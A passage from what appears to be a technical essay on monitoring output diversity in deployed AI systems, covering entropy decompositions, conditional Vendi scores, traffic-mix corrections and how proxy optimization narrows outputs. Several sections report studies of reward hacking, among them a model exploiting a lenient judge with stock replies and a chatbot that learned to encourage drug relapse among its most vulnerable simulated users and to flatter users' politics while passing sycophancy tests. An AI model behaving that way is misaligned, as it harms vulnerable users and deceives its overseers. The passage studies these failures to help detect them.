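| Marginal diversity, H(Y) | 1.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Within-input diversity, H(Y\|X) | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Input dependence, I(X;Y) | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |

Marginal diversity falls by a similar amount in both versions of June, but input dependence disappears in one and more than doubles in the other, specialized version. Within-input diversity falls further in the specialized version, so an operator who relied on that measure would draw the wrong conclusion.

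One half of the conjecture has some mathematical support. Wang and colleagues consider a system that starts using the same template, or the same random mix of templates, for a share α of its outputs regardless of the input, and otherwise behaves as before. They prove that its input dependence falls to at most (1 − α) times its old value. If a template appeared in 30% of outputs, 1 bit of input dependence would fall to 0.7 bits or less. The result requires the system to use the template equally often for every type of input.

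Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) produced something close to this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by training a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer was correct. Judges of this kind sometimes accept stock replies that contain no mathematics. In 12 of 36 runs, the model learned to exploit such a reply across many problems, and one reply usually crowded out the rest. They did not measure mutual information, but if a model gives the same reply to every problem, the reply carries no information about which problem it answers.

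This is weak evidence about how often such tricks arise, because the researchers had planted the replies in the model's earlier training. None of the three control runs without planted replies led to exploitation. The trick also took over only in runs on hard problems. The judges initially accepted about a fifth of the model's answers on hard problems, compared with nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted stock reply stood out more on the hard problems. A live system handles easy and hard inputs together. If it learned to use a stock reply only on the hard ones, its outputs would reveal how hard the input was, and their measured dependence on difficulty could rise.

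Low input dependence can also arise without any exploitation. Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to weak reward signals. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same prompt, and if all of them earn about the same reward, there is little training signal. Training is then driven mainly by regularization, the terms that keep the model close to its original behavior and keep its outputs random. These terms act the same way on every prompt, so they reduce the differences between the model's responses to different prompts.

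They tested this by training separate models on puzzles with different amounts of variation in reward. Training on the quarter of puzzles with the most variation gave 21.1% success and an input dependence score of 0.95, while training on the quarter with the least gave 11.0% and 0.73. Entropy was similar in both, at 2.02 and 1.87.

The proxy score may help distinguish the two causes. A trick spreads because it scores well, so the score should rise as input dependence falls. If the score is flat, weak feedback is a more likely explanation. But a real improvement would also raise the score, and some real improvements apply to every input, such as a clearer layout for all answers.

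The other half of the conjecture is more doubtful, because an exploit can be tailored to the input. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Only 2% of these users rewarded encouragement, and cues in their background descriptions distinguished them from the rest. The model learned to encourage the 2% while giving the others appropriate advice.

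If everyone got cautious advice before training, and perfectly targeted training then switched 2% of users to encouragement, marginal diversity and input dependence would both rise from zero to 0.14 bits. The system would have become harmful to its most vulnerable users without narrowing, and under the conjecture its higher input dependence would count as specialization. In the experiment, the usual tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change either. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not establish how often real feedback would teach a chatbot to do this.

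Ordinary sycophancy has the same structure. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, the model inferred a user's political opinion from a question and learned to agree with it strongly. If half the users hold opinion A and half hold opinion B, a chatbot that used to give everyone the same balanced answer now gives A to the first half and B to the second, as system S does. Its input dependence has risen by 1 bit because it tells people what they want to hear. An operator who measured tone instead of opinion might see input dependence fall, since every answer would now be equally flattering.

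The conjecture should therefore hold best when a proxy makes the same mistake on every input and the system knows little about who is scoring it. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on them on average. A chatbot that learns from its own users can often tell which users a trick will work on. A fall in input dependence is some evidence that a system is using a single trick or template, but a rise is poor evidence that it is serving its users better.

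### Conditional Vendi for text and images

The entropy identity needs a list of patterns and a list of input types, and free text and images come with neither. Jalali and colleagues get a similar split from similarities, by extending the Vendi Score. They make one table of the similarities between prompts and another of the similarities between outputs, then multiply the tables entry by entry. In the combined table, two prompt–output pairs are similar only if their prompts and their outputs are both similar. If VS(X), VS(Y) and VS(X,Y) are the Vendi Scores of the prompts, the outputs and the pairs, then

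VS(Y) = [VS(X,Y) / VS(X)] × [VS(X) · VS(Y) / VS(X,Y)]

The first bracket is the within-input factor, the Conditional Vendi Score, which equals the effective number of pairs divided by the effective number of prompts. The second bracket is the input-driven factor, which Jalali and colleagues call Information-Vendi. The factors multiply instead of adding because effective numbers are exponentials of entropies.

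With all-or-nothing similarity, system S has two distinct pairs and two distinct prompts, so its score of 2 splits into 1 × 2. System T gives both outputs for both types of input, so it has four distinct pairs and its score splits into 2 × 1.

This method uses similar prompts in place of repetitions of the same prompt, so it does not require several outputs for each prompt, which live logs rarely contain. The operator has to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as repetitions, as with input types. The within-input factor is always 1 if the similarity function counts every prompt as unique, and it equals the ordinary Vendi Score if the function counts all prompts as the same.

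Jalali and colleagues tested an image generator with up to ten kinds of animal. Some prompts named the animal and others just asked for "an animal". The ordinary Vendi Score rose with the number of kinds in both cases. The within-input factor rose clearly when the prompts didn't name the animal, but only slightly when they did. An operator using this factor would be less likely to mistake variety in users' prompts for variety that comes from the generator.

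Calculating the factor separately for different kinds of prompt can reveal uneven variety. For one image generator, it was 82.8 for prompts about dogs and 21.3 for prompts about airplanes. Dogs may vary more in appearance than airplanes, so it is more useful to compare each figure with an earlier one for the same category. For short stories by Llama 2, an older language model, raising the temperature setting, which controls randomness, from 0.4 to 1.3 increased the factor from 45.4 to 49.6. An increase is expected, but this one is small for such a large change in temperature.

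On captioned images, the measure needs close to 15,000 samples to stabilize, even when it is computed from only the largest eigenvalues. The full version had not stabilized after 25,000 samples.

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, used the same measure to compare models with their training data. They took short openings from the training text of three families of open language models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, and compared the models' continuations with the original ones. With 20,000 samples, the original continuations for OLMo had a within-input score of 338.6, while the model scored 297.3 when it sampled from its full distribution and 218.9 when it always chose the most probable next token. The other families were also narrower than their training text, and image generators were narrower than real images. For example, Stable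 Diffusion XL scored 30.3 on a set of captions for which the real images scored 40.5.

The gap generally grew with the number of samples and shrank when the openings were longer. For GPT-Neo, with 16-token continuations, it averaged 57.2 after 8-token openings and 12.8 after 32-token openings. A longer opening further constrains what can come next, so continuations by both people and models vary less.

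The similarity-based measure is not a literal count of outputs per input. A model that always chooses the most probable next token gives the same continuation every time it sees the same opening, so its within-input entropy is zero and its effective number should be 1. It scored 218.9 because the measure treats similar openings as near repetitions and counts differences between their continuations as within-input variety. Wu and Farnia point out that, unlike H(Y|X), the measure is not an average of separate entropies for each input. Its values are comparable only between systems or periods that share the same inputs, similarity functions and sample size.

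Pythia and GPT-Neo were trained only to predict text, with no clicks, ratings or reward model to exploit. A chatbot whose answers are less varied than human writing may therefore have been narrow before anyone optimized it for users' approval. Comparing a live system with its own earlier version on the same inputs is more useful than comparing it with human writing.

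## Changes in the mix of incoming traffic

A mix shift is a change in the proportions of different types of input. A live service rarely receives the same inputs in two periods, so the diversity of its outputs can change simply because people ask for different things. Anthropic (2026) reports that personal matters account for about 35% of conversations with its chatbot Claude on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. About 20% of work conversations produce a document or report, compared with 6% of personal ones, so the variety of Claude's outputs probably changes between weekdays and weekends, even with no change to the model.

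Comparing Saturdays with Saturdays removes the weekly cycle but not slower trends. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) find that requests to create new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of Claude's traffic in eight months, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. ChatGPT's users are also becoming more diverse and using it for a broader range of tasks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

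### How a mix shift imitates or hides narrowing

Suppose a chatbot receives open questions, such as requests for gift ideas, and lookups, such as the capital of Peru. Its within-input entropy is 3 bits for open questions and 0.5 bits for lookups. If the two types are equally common, the average is 1.75 bits.

If lookups grow from 50% to 80% of traffic and the policy stays the same, the average entropy falls to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0 bits. If the mix stays at 50/50 but the entropy for open questions halves from 3 bits to 1.5, the average also falls to 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0 bits. A chart of the average would look the same in both cases, but the chatbot's outputs have narrowed only in the second.

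A change in the traffic mix can also hide narrowing. Suppose 20% of the chatbot's traffic is open questions and 80% is lookups, with an average entropy of 1.0 bits. The entropy for open questions then halves to 1.5 bits, while an advertising campaign raises their share to 50%. The average is still 1.0 bits, although the effective number of answers to an open question has fallen from 8 to 2.8.

### Separating composition from behavior

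Demographers have the same problem with death rates, because an older population has more deaths even if people of each age are equally healthy. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference between two such averages. If w_x is the share of input type x, h_x is its entropy, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later periods, the change in the average is

Σ_x (w_x1 − w_x0)(h_x0 + h_x1)/2 + Σ_x (h_x1 − h_x0)(w_x0 + w_x1)/2

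The sum containing changes in shares is the composition term, and the sum containing changes in entropy is the behavior term. When the advertising campaign hides the narrowing, the composition term is 0.3 × 2.25 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.525 bits, which exactly cancels the behavior term of −1.5 × 0.35 = −0.525 bits.

| What happens | Average entropy | Composition term | Behavior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lookups, same policy | 1.75 → 1.0 | −0.75 | 0 |
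| Same mix, narrower open answers | 1.75 → 1.0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| More open questions, narrower open answers | 1.0 → 1.0 | +0.525 | −0.525 |
| More lookups, narrower open answers | 1.75 → 0.7 | −0.525 | −0.525 |

When both the mix and the policy change, the split between their effects depends on a convention. In the last row, the behavior term would be −0.75 bits at the old mix and −0.3 bits at the new one, because narrower answers to open questions matter less when fewer people ask such questions. Kitagawa's formula averages the two values.

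Vaupel and Canudas-Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* gives a version for continuous change, which suits a daily chart. Its composition term is the covariance across input types between entropy and growth rate, so average entropy falls when low-entropy types grow fastest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to any number of factors, so an operator could separate a shift in topics from a shift in languages. The manual also includes a warning that regression measures something different. For example, race may strongly predict who is poor, while changes in racial composition explain little of a change in the poverty rate. Similarly, input type may predict output diversity well, but if the mix of types hasn't changed, the mix explains none of a fall in diversity.

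The behavior term includes everything the input types don't capture, including how users behave. Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its programming tool, than in its other apps. About a third of the gap came from a different mix of outputs. The rest came from more delegation on the same kinds of output, which partly reflects how people used the tools. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the other apps, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

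### Reweighting pooled outputs

Kitagawa's formula works for within-input entropy because within-input entropy is an average over input types. Pooled entropy is not such an average, because it also includes input dependence, as the entropy identity shows. System S always answers type 1 with A and type 2 with B, so its entropy is zero for both types. Its pooled entropy is 1 bit when the types are equally common, but it falls to 0.72 bits if type 1 shrinks to 20% of traffic.

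The operator therefore has to reweight the outputs to a fixed reference mix before computing the entropy:

p\*(y) = Σ_x w\*_x p(y|x)

H\*(Y) = −Σ_y p\*(y) log₂ p\*(y)

Here w\*_x is the share of type x in the reference mix. In practice, each logged output of type x gets the weight w\*_x / w_x. Demographers call this standardization. It is also needed for other measures that are not averages over types, such as the sum of squared shares and the Gini coefficient.

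In the headline example, health and politics each made up half of the stories in March. If an epidemic had raised health to 80% and the system had kept the same mix of headline types within each topic, 52% of headlines would have been teasers, 36% questions, 8% lists and 4% summaries. Pooled entropy would have fallen from 1.85 to 1.50 bits. Giving each health headline a weight of 0.625 and each politics headline a weight of 2.5 restores the original topic shares and the entropy of 1.85 bits. The weighted estimate is noisier because a few politics headlines strongly affect it, so 10,000 weighted headlines are roughly as informative as 6,400 unweighted ones.

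The choice of reference mix can reverse the result. If the entropy for open questions falls by 1.5 bits and the entropy for lookups rises by 0.5 bits, the standardized average falls by 0.5 bits with a mix of 50% open questions and 50% lookups, but rises by 0.1 bits with 20% open questions and 80% lookups. An operator should choose the mix before looking at the results, keep it fixed, and also report each type separately.

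### Longer and more specific prompts

The mix can also shift within a type of request, for example when people start to write in more detail. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, studied this with prompts of 250 to 450 words. They gave image generators the first sentence, the first three sentences or the whole prompt, and generated images from six random seeds each time. In every model they tested, the Vendi Score fell as the prompt got longer. With full prompts, the four main models averaged between 1.3 and 1.9 under one image embedding, where six completely different images would score 6. In one example, even features that the prompt left open, such as hairstyle and background, became more alike.

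Truncating a prompt removes both words and details, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025) varied specificity directly in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*. In one test they added detail to short captions, and in another they replaced a broad class of object, such as "stringed instrument", with narrower ones. Diversity fell in both tests for all the models and sampling methods they compared.

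When Zhang and colleagues moved on to much longer captions, diversity leveled off at about 30 words for most models. They suggest that the models may fail to follow all the extra details. Ruan and colleagues found that it kept falling, but more and more slowly. They describe the diversity at prompt length ℓ as

D(ℓ) = D₀ − α log(1 + ℓ/ℓ₀)

where D₀ is the diversity for very short prompts, α sets the rate of decline and ℓ₀ is a constant. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because a logarithmic decline is nearly flat over a limited range of long prompts. Ruan and colleagues derive the formula from assumptions about how details constrain an image, and they leave a rigorous account to future work.

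Ruan and colleagues also argue that a longer prompt cannot raise entropy, because extra information cannot increase uncertainty. That holds on average over the details someone might add, but a particular detail can still increase variety. A vague prompt can also produce narrow outputs if the model never trained on vague prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on artificial data with only specific labels, such as "white cat" and "black cat". When they prompted it with "cat", using a setting that makes models follow prompts more strongly, its outputs fell between the two groups and had a Vendi Score of 1.03, compared with 1.82 for the real data. Operators should therefore measure how prompt length affects their own system instead of using a curve from another model.

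An operator who has only one label for all these requests may mistake a change in traffic for a change in the model. If "image request" is a single input type and users start writing longer prompts, the resulting fall in diversity will appear in the behavior term even though the model hasn't changed.

### Reweighting, matching and frozen probes

Reweighting by input type is the easiest remedy because it needs only labeled logs. It fails when the types are too coarse, as with the image requests. Finer types help only if each still has enough outputs for a reliable estimate.

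Reweighting also fails when input types are new. After Anthropic gave Claude tools for searching the web and doing research, internet-based research tasks rose from 0.003% to 0.27% of its traffic. In a sample of a million conversations, that is a rise from 30 conversations to 2,700. Thirty conversations are too few to show much about how Claude used to handle such tasks, and reweighting to the old mix would give each new one a weight of about 1/90, which nearly discards them. Reporting new types separately is better until there is enough earlier data for comparison.

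Labels can also change when the classifier does. Appel and colleagues had switched to a newer model for classifying conversations, and it labeled 49% of them as automated, meaning that the user mostly handed over the task. The old classifier labeled 45% of the same data as automated. An operator comparing two periods should therefore relabel both with one classifier. Appel and colleagues also checked whether a change in tasks explained a rise in simple delegation from 27% to 39% of conversations. The rise appeared across a wide range of occupational categories, which is good evidence that the mix of tasks was not responsible.

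Instead of sorting inputs into fixed types, the operator can match each recent input with a similar one from the earlier period, using features such as topic, language and length, and compare the diversity of the two matched sets of outputs. Length should be a separate requirement, because an embedding that captures only meaning could pair a five-word prompt with a 300-word prompt on the same subject. Matching excludes inputs with no close counterpart, so it can't assess new kinds of input either, and the result may describe only the recent traffic that most resembles the earlier traffic.

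The Conditional Vendi Score still works best on matched prompts. As Jalali and colleagues show, it combines the diversity of different prompt categories, so a shift in traffic between categories can change the score.

A frozen probe set is a fixed collection of inputs that the operator runs through every release, several times each. Using the same inputs holds the mix constant, and repeating each one shows directly how much the outputs vary for a given input. The operator should rerun the old release alongside the new one instead of relying on saved outputs. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* when they replayed people's prompts on two image models. They generated ten images per prompt and ran everything at the same time on the same infrastructure, even prompts whose images they already had, so that gradual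 changes in the models or their settings would not distort the comparison.

Probe sets become outdated as traffic changes. If Anthropic had frozen one in early 2025, it would have contained almost no internet research. The operator can add new probes and run the old and new sets on the same release to link the two series of measurements. Probes can also leak into training if developers tune the system against them or if the training data includes the logs they came from. The model's outputs might then stay varied on the probes while narrowing everywhere else. The operator can partly guard against this by keeping some probes secret and comparing the outputs they produce with outputs from fresh inputs of the same type.

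Some inputs are also hard to replay. In a long conversation, a user's later messages respond to the chatbot's earlier answers, so they may make no sense after a different model's answers. A recommender's input includes the user's history and the available catalog, so the operator has to save both.

### When the system changes its own inputs

A deployed system often partly shapes the mix of traffic it receives, which none of these remedies takes into account. Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned 1,893 people to an older image model, DALL-E 2, or to one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Each person had at least ten tries at reproducing a target picture. One version of DALL-E 3 was set up to use prompts as written, and people assigned to it wrote prompts 24% longer than people with DALL-E 2, a gap that widened over successive tries. They were also more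 likely to reuse or refine their previous prompt. Because the assignment was random, the model caused the difference in prompts.

Under the logarithmic formula, making prompts 24% longer would lower diversity by at most about a tenth as much as making them ten times longer. The effect is small for one release but could build up over many. An operator who standardized for prompt length at each release would remove it.

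The same experiment shows how arbitrary the split can be. The version of DALL-E 3 that used prompts as written raised the average similarity between people's images and the target by 0.0164. When Jahani and colleagues ran the old prompts on the new model, similarity rose by 0.0084, so they attribute about half of the improvement to the model and the rest to better prompts. But the new prompts raised similarity by only 0.0020 on the old model, so counting the prompts first leaves 0.0144, or 88%, for the model. With Kitagawa's midpoint, the model's share is about 70%. In another sense, the whole improvement is due to the model, since people wrote the better prompts in response to the model they had.

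A system can also change its inputs directly. By default, GPT-4 rewrote users' prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, usually adding detail, and users didn't see the changes. With this rewriting on, people lost 58% of the gain from using the better model. Rewriting can increase or reduce diversity. Zhang and colleagues had a language model expand each short caption into many different ones, and the resulting images were sometimes more varied than real photographs. An operator who classifies the rewritten prompts would mistake a change in the rewriter for a change in the traffic mix. It is safer to classify what the user typed and to start any replay from that text.

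The mix also depends on which users stay. Suppose the chatbot's answers to open questions narrow from 3 bits to 1.5, and people with such questions leave until they make up only 20% of traffic. The average falls from 1.75 to 0.7 bits, as in the last row of the table. Kitagawa's formula assigns half of that fall to the composition term, and standardizing to the old 50/50 mix shows a fall of 0.75 bits instead of 1.05. But the policy caused the whole fall, including the part that standardization removes. If the policy had driven people away with answers that were worse but just as varied, the behavior term would be zero.

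This problem is worse for recommenders, because their past outputs shape the history they use as input. If a music service plays someone mostly sad piano music for a year, her history will suggest that she wants sad piano music. An operator who compares only users with similar recent histories will then find that the service treats her as it always treated such users, and will miss that the service itself shaped her history.

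A partial solution is to define input types by things the system could not have influenced, such as the interests people stated when they joined. The operator can then follow everyone who joined in the same month, use that group's original mix as the reference, and report how many people of each type have left. This works less well for people who joined years ago, because their interests may have changed since then for reasons unrelated to the service.

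Reporting the raw and standardized figures together also helps. If the raw figure falls much further than the standardized one, the operator should find out whether the mix changed because of the system or for an outside reason, such as a tax deadline or an advertising campaign. Logs alone often can't show which, but randomly assigning users to the old or new policy can. Outside events affect both groups equally, so any lasting difference in what they ask for is an effect of the policy.

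## The argument from proxy optimization to narrowing

The case for treating narrowing as a warning sign has four premises:

1. Stronger optimization moves probability toward the highest-scoring outputs.
2. Where the proxy errs upward, the highest scores contain more than their share of errors.
3. If many inputs share an error, one pattern can win on all of them.
4. Retraining on the system's own outputs, and on the feedback they receive, entrenches the winner.

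If all four premises hold, a system that exploits its proxy will usually narrow its outputs. But an operator who sees narrowing needs to infer exploitation from it, and the premises do not justify that inference.

### How optimization concentrates outputs

Reinforcement learning for language models often maximizes the average proxy score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. The policy that does best under this rule is

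p_new(y) = p_old(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where s(y) is the proxy score of output y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Any policy falls short of the value β ln Z by β times its KL divergence from p_new. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so every other policy does worse.

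The coefficient β is the price of moving away from the old policy. Its effect is easiest to see in the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, where Z cancels:

p_new(a)/p_new(b) = [p_old(a)/p_old(b)] · exp((s(a) − s(b))/β)

If output a outscores output b by β, the odds of producing a rather than b are multiplied by e, about 2.7. A lead of 5β multiplies them by about 148. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a β so low that effectively only one solution remains. At that setting, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

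*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, describes the two extremes of β. A large β keeps the policy close to the old one and improves the score only a little. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring output, provided there is only one. A ranker that always shows the item with the highest predicted score is already at the second extreme.

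Entropy can still rise early in optimization. If the old policy gives one poor answer 90% of the time, moving probability to several better answers makes the system's outputs more varied at first.

### The same narrowing from a correct proxy and a faulty one

Suppose a system chooses among four equally likely outputs, A, B, C and D, with true values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. A correct proxy scores each output at its true value. A faulty proxy does the same, except that it scores D at 1.2.

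| | Share of A | Share of D | Entropy (bits) | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Faulty proxy, β = 0.1 | 11% | 83% | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Correct proxy, β = 0.1 | 66% | 0.4% | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| Correct proxy, β = 0.064 | 80% | 0.03% | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Optimizing either proxy at β = 0.1 narrows the system's outputs. The faulty proxy narrows them more, to 0.86 bits of entropy, but slightly stronger optimization of the correct proxy produces the same entropy, so the difference can't be used to tell the proxies apart. At 0.86 bits, the mean true value is 0.98 with the correct proxy and 0.58 with the faulty one. The mean proxy score rises in every case, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

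Narrowing therefore follows from optimization itself, and whether it does harm depends on the proxy's error. GX-Chen and colleagues similarly argue that, in training, the loss of diversity is the correct solution to the objective designers chose, so a better algorithm would not remove it. Liu and colleagues also argue that imperfect rewards are only part of the cause of this loss.

### Errors among the highest scores

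*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways a proxy can fail under optimization, two of which concern selection. In regressional Goodhart, the case Gao and colleagues analyzed, the proxy equals the true value plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy value partly selects for high error.

For normally distributed quality and error, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the amount by which the best-scoring of N candidates is overrated on average:

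m_N √(V(1 − λ))

Here m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, V is the variance of the error, and λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner among 10 candidates is overrated by 1.09 and the winner among 1,000 by 2.29. But the winner's true quality exceeds the average by the same amounts, so selecting from more candidates still helps.

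Random error can do harm when most proposed changes are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers quality by e, measured with noise whose standard deviation is also e. A rule that accepts any change with a positive measurement accepts about 16% of such changes. The accepted changes appear to raise quality by 0.53e on average, although each lowers it by e. A product team that tests many poor ideas and launches the apparent winners has this problem even if its metric is right on average.

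In extremal Goodhart, the proxy is accurate on ordinary outputs, but optimization leads to unusual ones where it is wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it can handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A statistician can correct for random error by shrinking high scores toward the average, but data on ordinary outputs may not show what happens far outside their range.

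*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the usual precautions fail. A model learns from data in which treatments of every strength were equally likely, and its average error can be arbitrarily small. Yet it predicts the best result at the maximum strength, where the real result is zero. Testing the model on separate data from the same distribution would not expose the mistake, because those data almost never include the treatment it recommends.

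The four outputs can show this too. Suppose D starts at 0.1% of outputs instead of 25%, with A, B and C equally common. The faulty proxy's average error on the old outputs is then only 0.0007, and optimization has the following effects:

| β | Share of D | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| 0.10 | 1.5% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.29 |
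| 0.05 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 0.04 | 29% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

True value rises and then falls, as in the training runs that exhibited over-optimization. Entropy falls while the system is improving, then rises slightly, from 1.10 to 1.18 bits, as D takes over from A and true value drops. An alarm based on entropy could therefore go off while the system was improving and stop as it got worse.

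How far true quality can fall depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme values are very rare, and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score and be no better than the original. In most of the paper's tests, the scores of two open reward models looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

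*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true quality. In its main counterexample, the largest errors occur where true quality is lowest, and quality goes to zero as selection gets stricter. An automatic judge makes this kind of error when it gives a high score to a stock reply that contains no mathematics. In the counterexample, quality falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so an operator can't rule out harm just by checking that extreme scores are rare.

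### Errors that many inputs share

An error in the proxy narrows a system's pooled outputs most when it rewards the same pattern on many inputs. Answer length is probably one such pattern. Gao and colleagues explain that a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality because informative answers tend to be long. Optimization can then make answers to almost any question longer without making them better.

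*Verbalized Sampling* argues that the people who compare answers also systematically favor familiar text, and that this bias is central to the loss of diversity. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the preference remains when the answers are equally correct. More preference data won't remove the bias, because a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will reproduce it.

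The exponential formula shows how much a taste for familiarity can matter. Suppose raters add α ln p_old(y) to an answer's true value v(y), so that likelier answers get a bonus. The optimum becomes

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(v(y)/β)

If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, they end at 69% and 31% when α equals β, and at 92% and 8% when α is five times β. The favored answer differs from one question to the next, so this bias should reduce the diversity of answers to a single input more reliably than the diversity of all outputs pooled.

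But exploits don't have to share a pattern. The chatbot that learned to encourage only its most vulnerable simulated users had an exploit specific to certain inputs, and its outputs could have become more varied as a result. There can also be many exploits. If D in the first example were 16 equally common variants, each scored at 1.2, together they would make up the same 83% of outputs, and mean true value would again be 0.58, but entropy would rise from 3.0 to 4.2 bits. The operator would see narrowing only after grouping the variants into one pattern, which requires knowing what they have in common.

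An exploit can also be too rare to affect diversity. Kwa and colleagues' proof relies on outputs with enormous scoring errors. If a system produces an output overrated by 1,000 points once in every thousand responses, its average score rises by one point while 99.9% of its behavior stays the same. This was not a practical danger for the reward model they searched, because using the best exploit they found in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

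### How retraining entrenches a winner

If each release treats the previous release as the old policy, the penalty limits each step but not the total distance. After k rounds with the same scores, the formula gives

p_k(y) ∝ p_0(y) · exp(k · s(y)/β)

Ten mild rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. In the first example, one such round would raise D's share only from 25% to 31%, but ten would raise it to 83%. An operator who compares each release only with the previous one may never see a large change.

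Retraining can also favor whatever is already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze training that simply maximizes the average score. For outputs i and j, they derive

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the score of output i minus the current average. Suppose two equally good outputs make up 40% and 20% of the total and each scores 1, while everything else scores 0. The average is 0.6, so both good outputs have an advantage of 0.4. The first has an update of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second has one of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the more common output pulls further ahead although it is no better.

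Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse unavoidable and describe the growth as exponential. Both claims are too strong for outputs with equal scores. If every output scored the same, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. If some outputs score worse, the advantage of the better ones shrinks as the worse ones disappear, which slows the process.

The training method matters too. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, compare how three methods treat equally correct solutions:

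- STaR, which retrains a model on its own correct solutions, lets the most common one win.
- GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt, preserves their proportions on average. Random sampling can still make the proportions drift, since a solution with a 10% share will be absent from 43% of batches of eight attempts.
- DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, evens the proportions out.

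The two analyses disagree about GRPO because they assume different rules for how an update changes probabilities. GRPO did collapse in an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where the task was to find high-reward regions of a grid. The trained policy put most of its probability on one of four equally good regions.

Entrenchment can occur even when the proxy has no errors. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a program that checked the final answers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the model's single-attempt success rate on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Although the checker was right, training kept reinforcing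 correct solutions that were already common, and alternatives disappeared. A user who asks once would hardly notice, but one who repeatedly asks for a different approach would be worse off.

Once a pattern becomes rare, it can be hard to recover. Liu and colleagues point out that training uses only outputs the current model produces, so a pattern that stops appearing gets no reward, and the penalty no longer protects it. Recommenders have a similar loop, because an item that nobody sees collects no clicks.

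### Whether ties and regularization preserve variety

Under the exponential formula, outputs with equal scores keep their old proportions at any β, which is one reason to expect less narrowing. A proxy that only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones therefore does not favor one right answer over another. But GX-Chen and colleagues note that a right answer that was rare before training also stays rare relative to the other right ones.

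The other is the regularization penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every output that the old policy could produce, and concludes that regularization prevents collapse. That is true only in the narrow sense that none of these probabilities falls to zero. In the first example at β = 0.02, the faulty proxy leaves C with a probability of about one in 485 million, so users would almost never see it.

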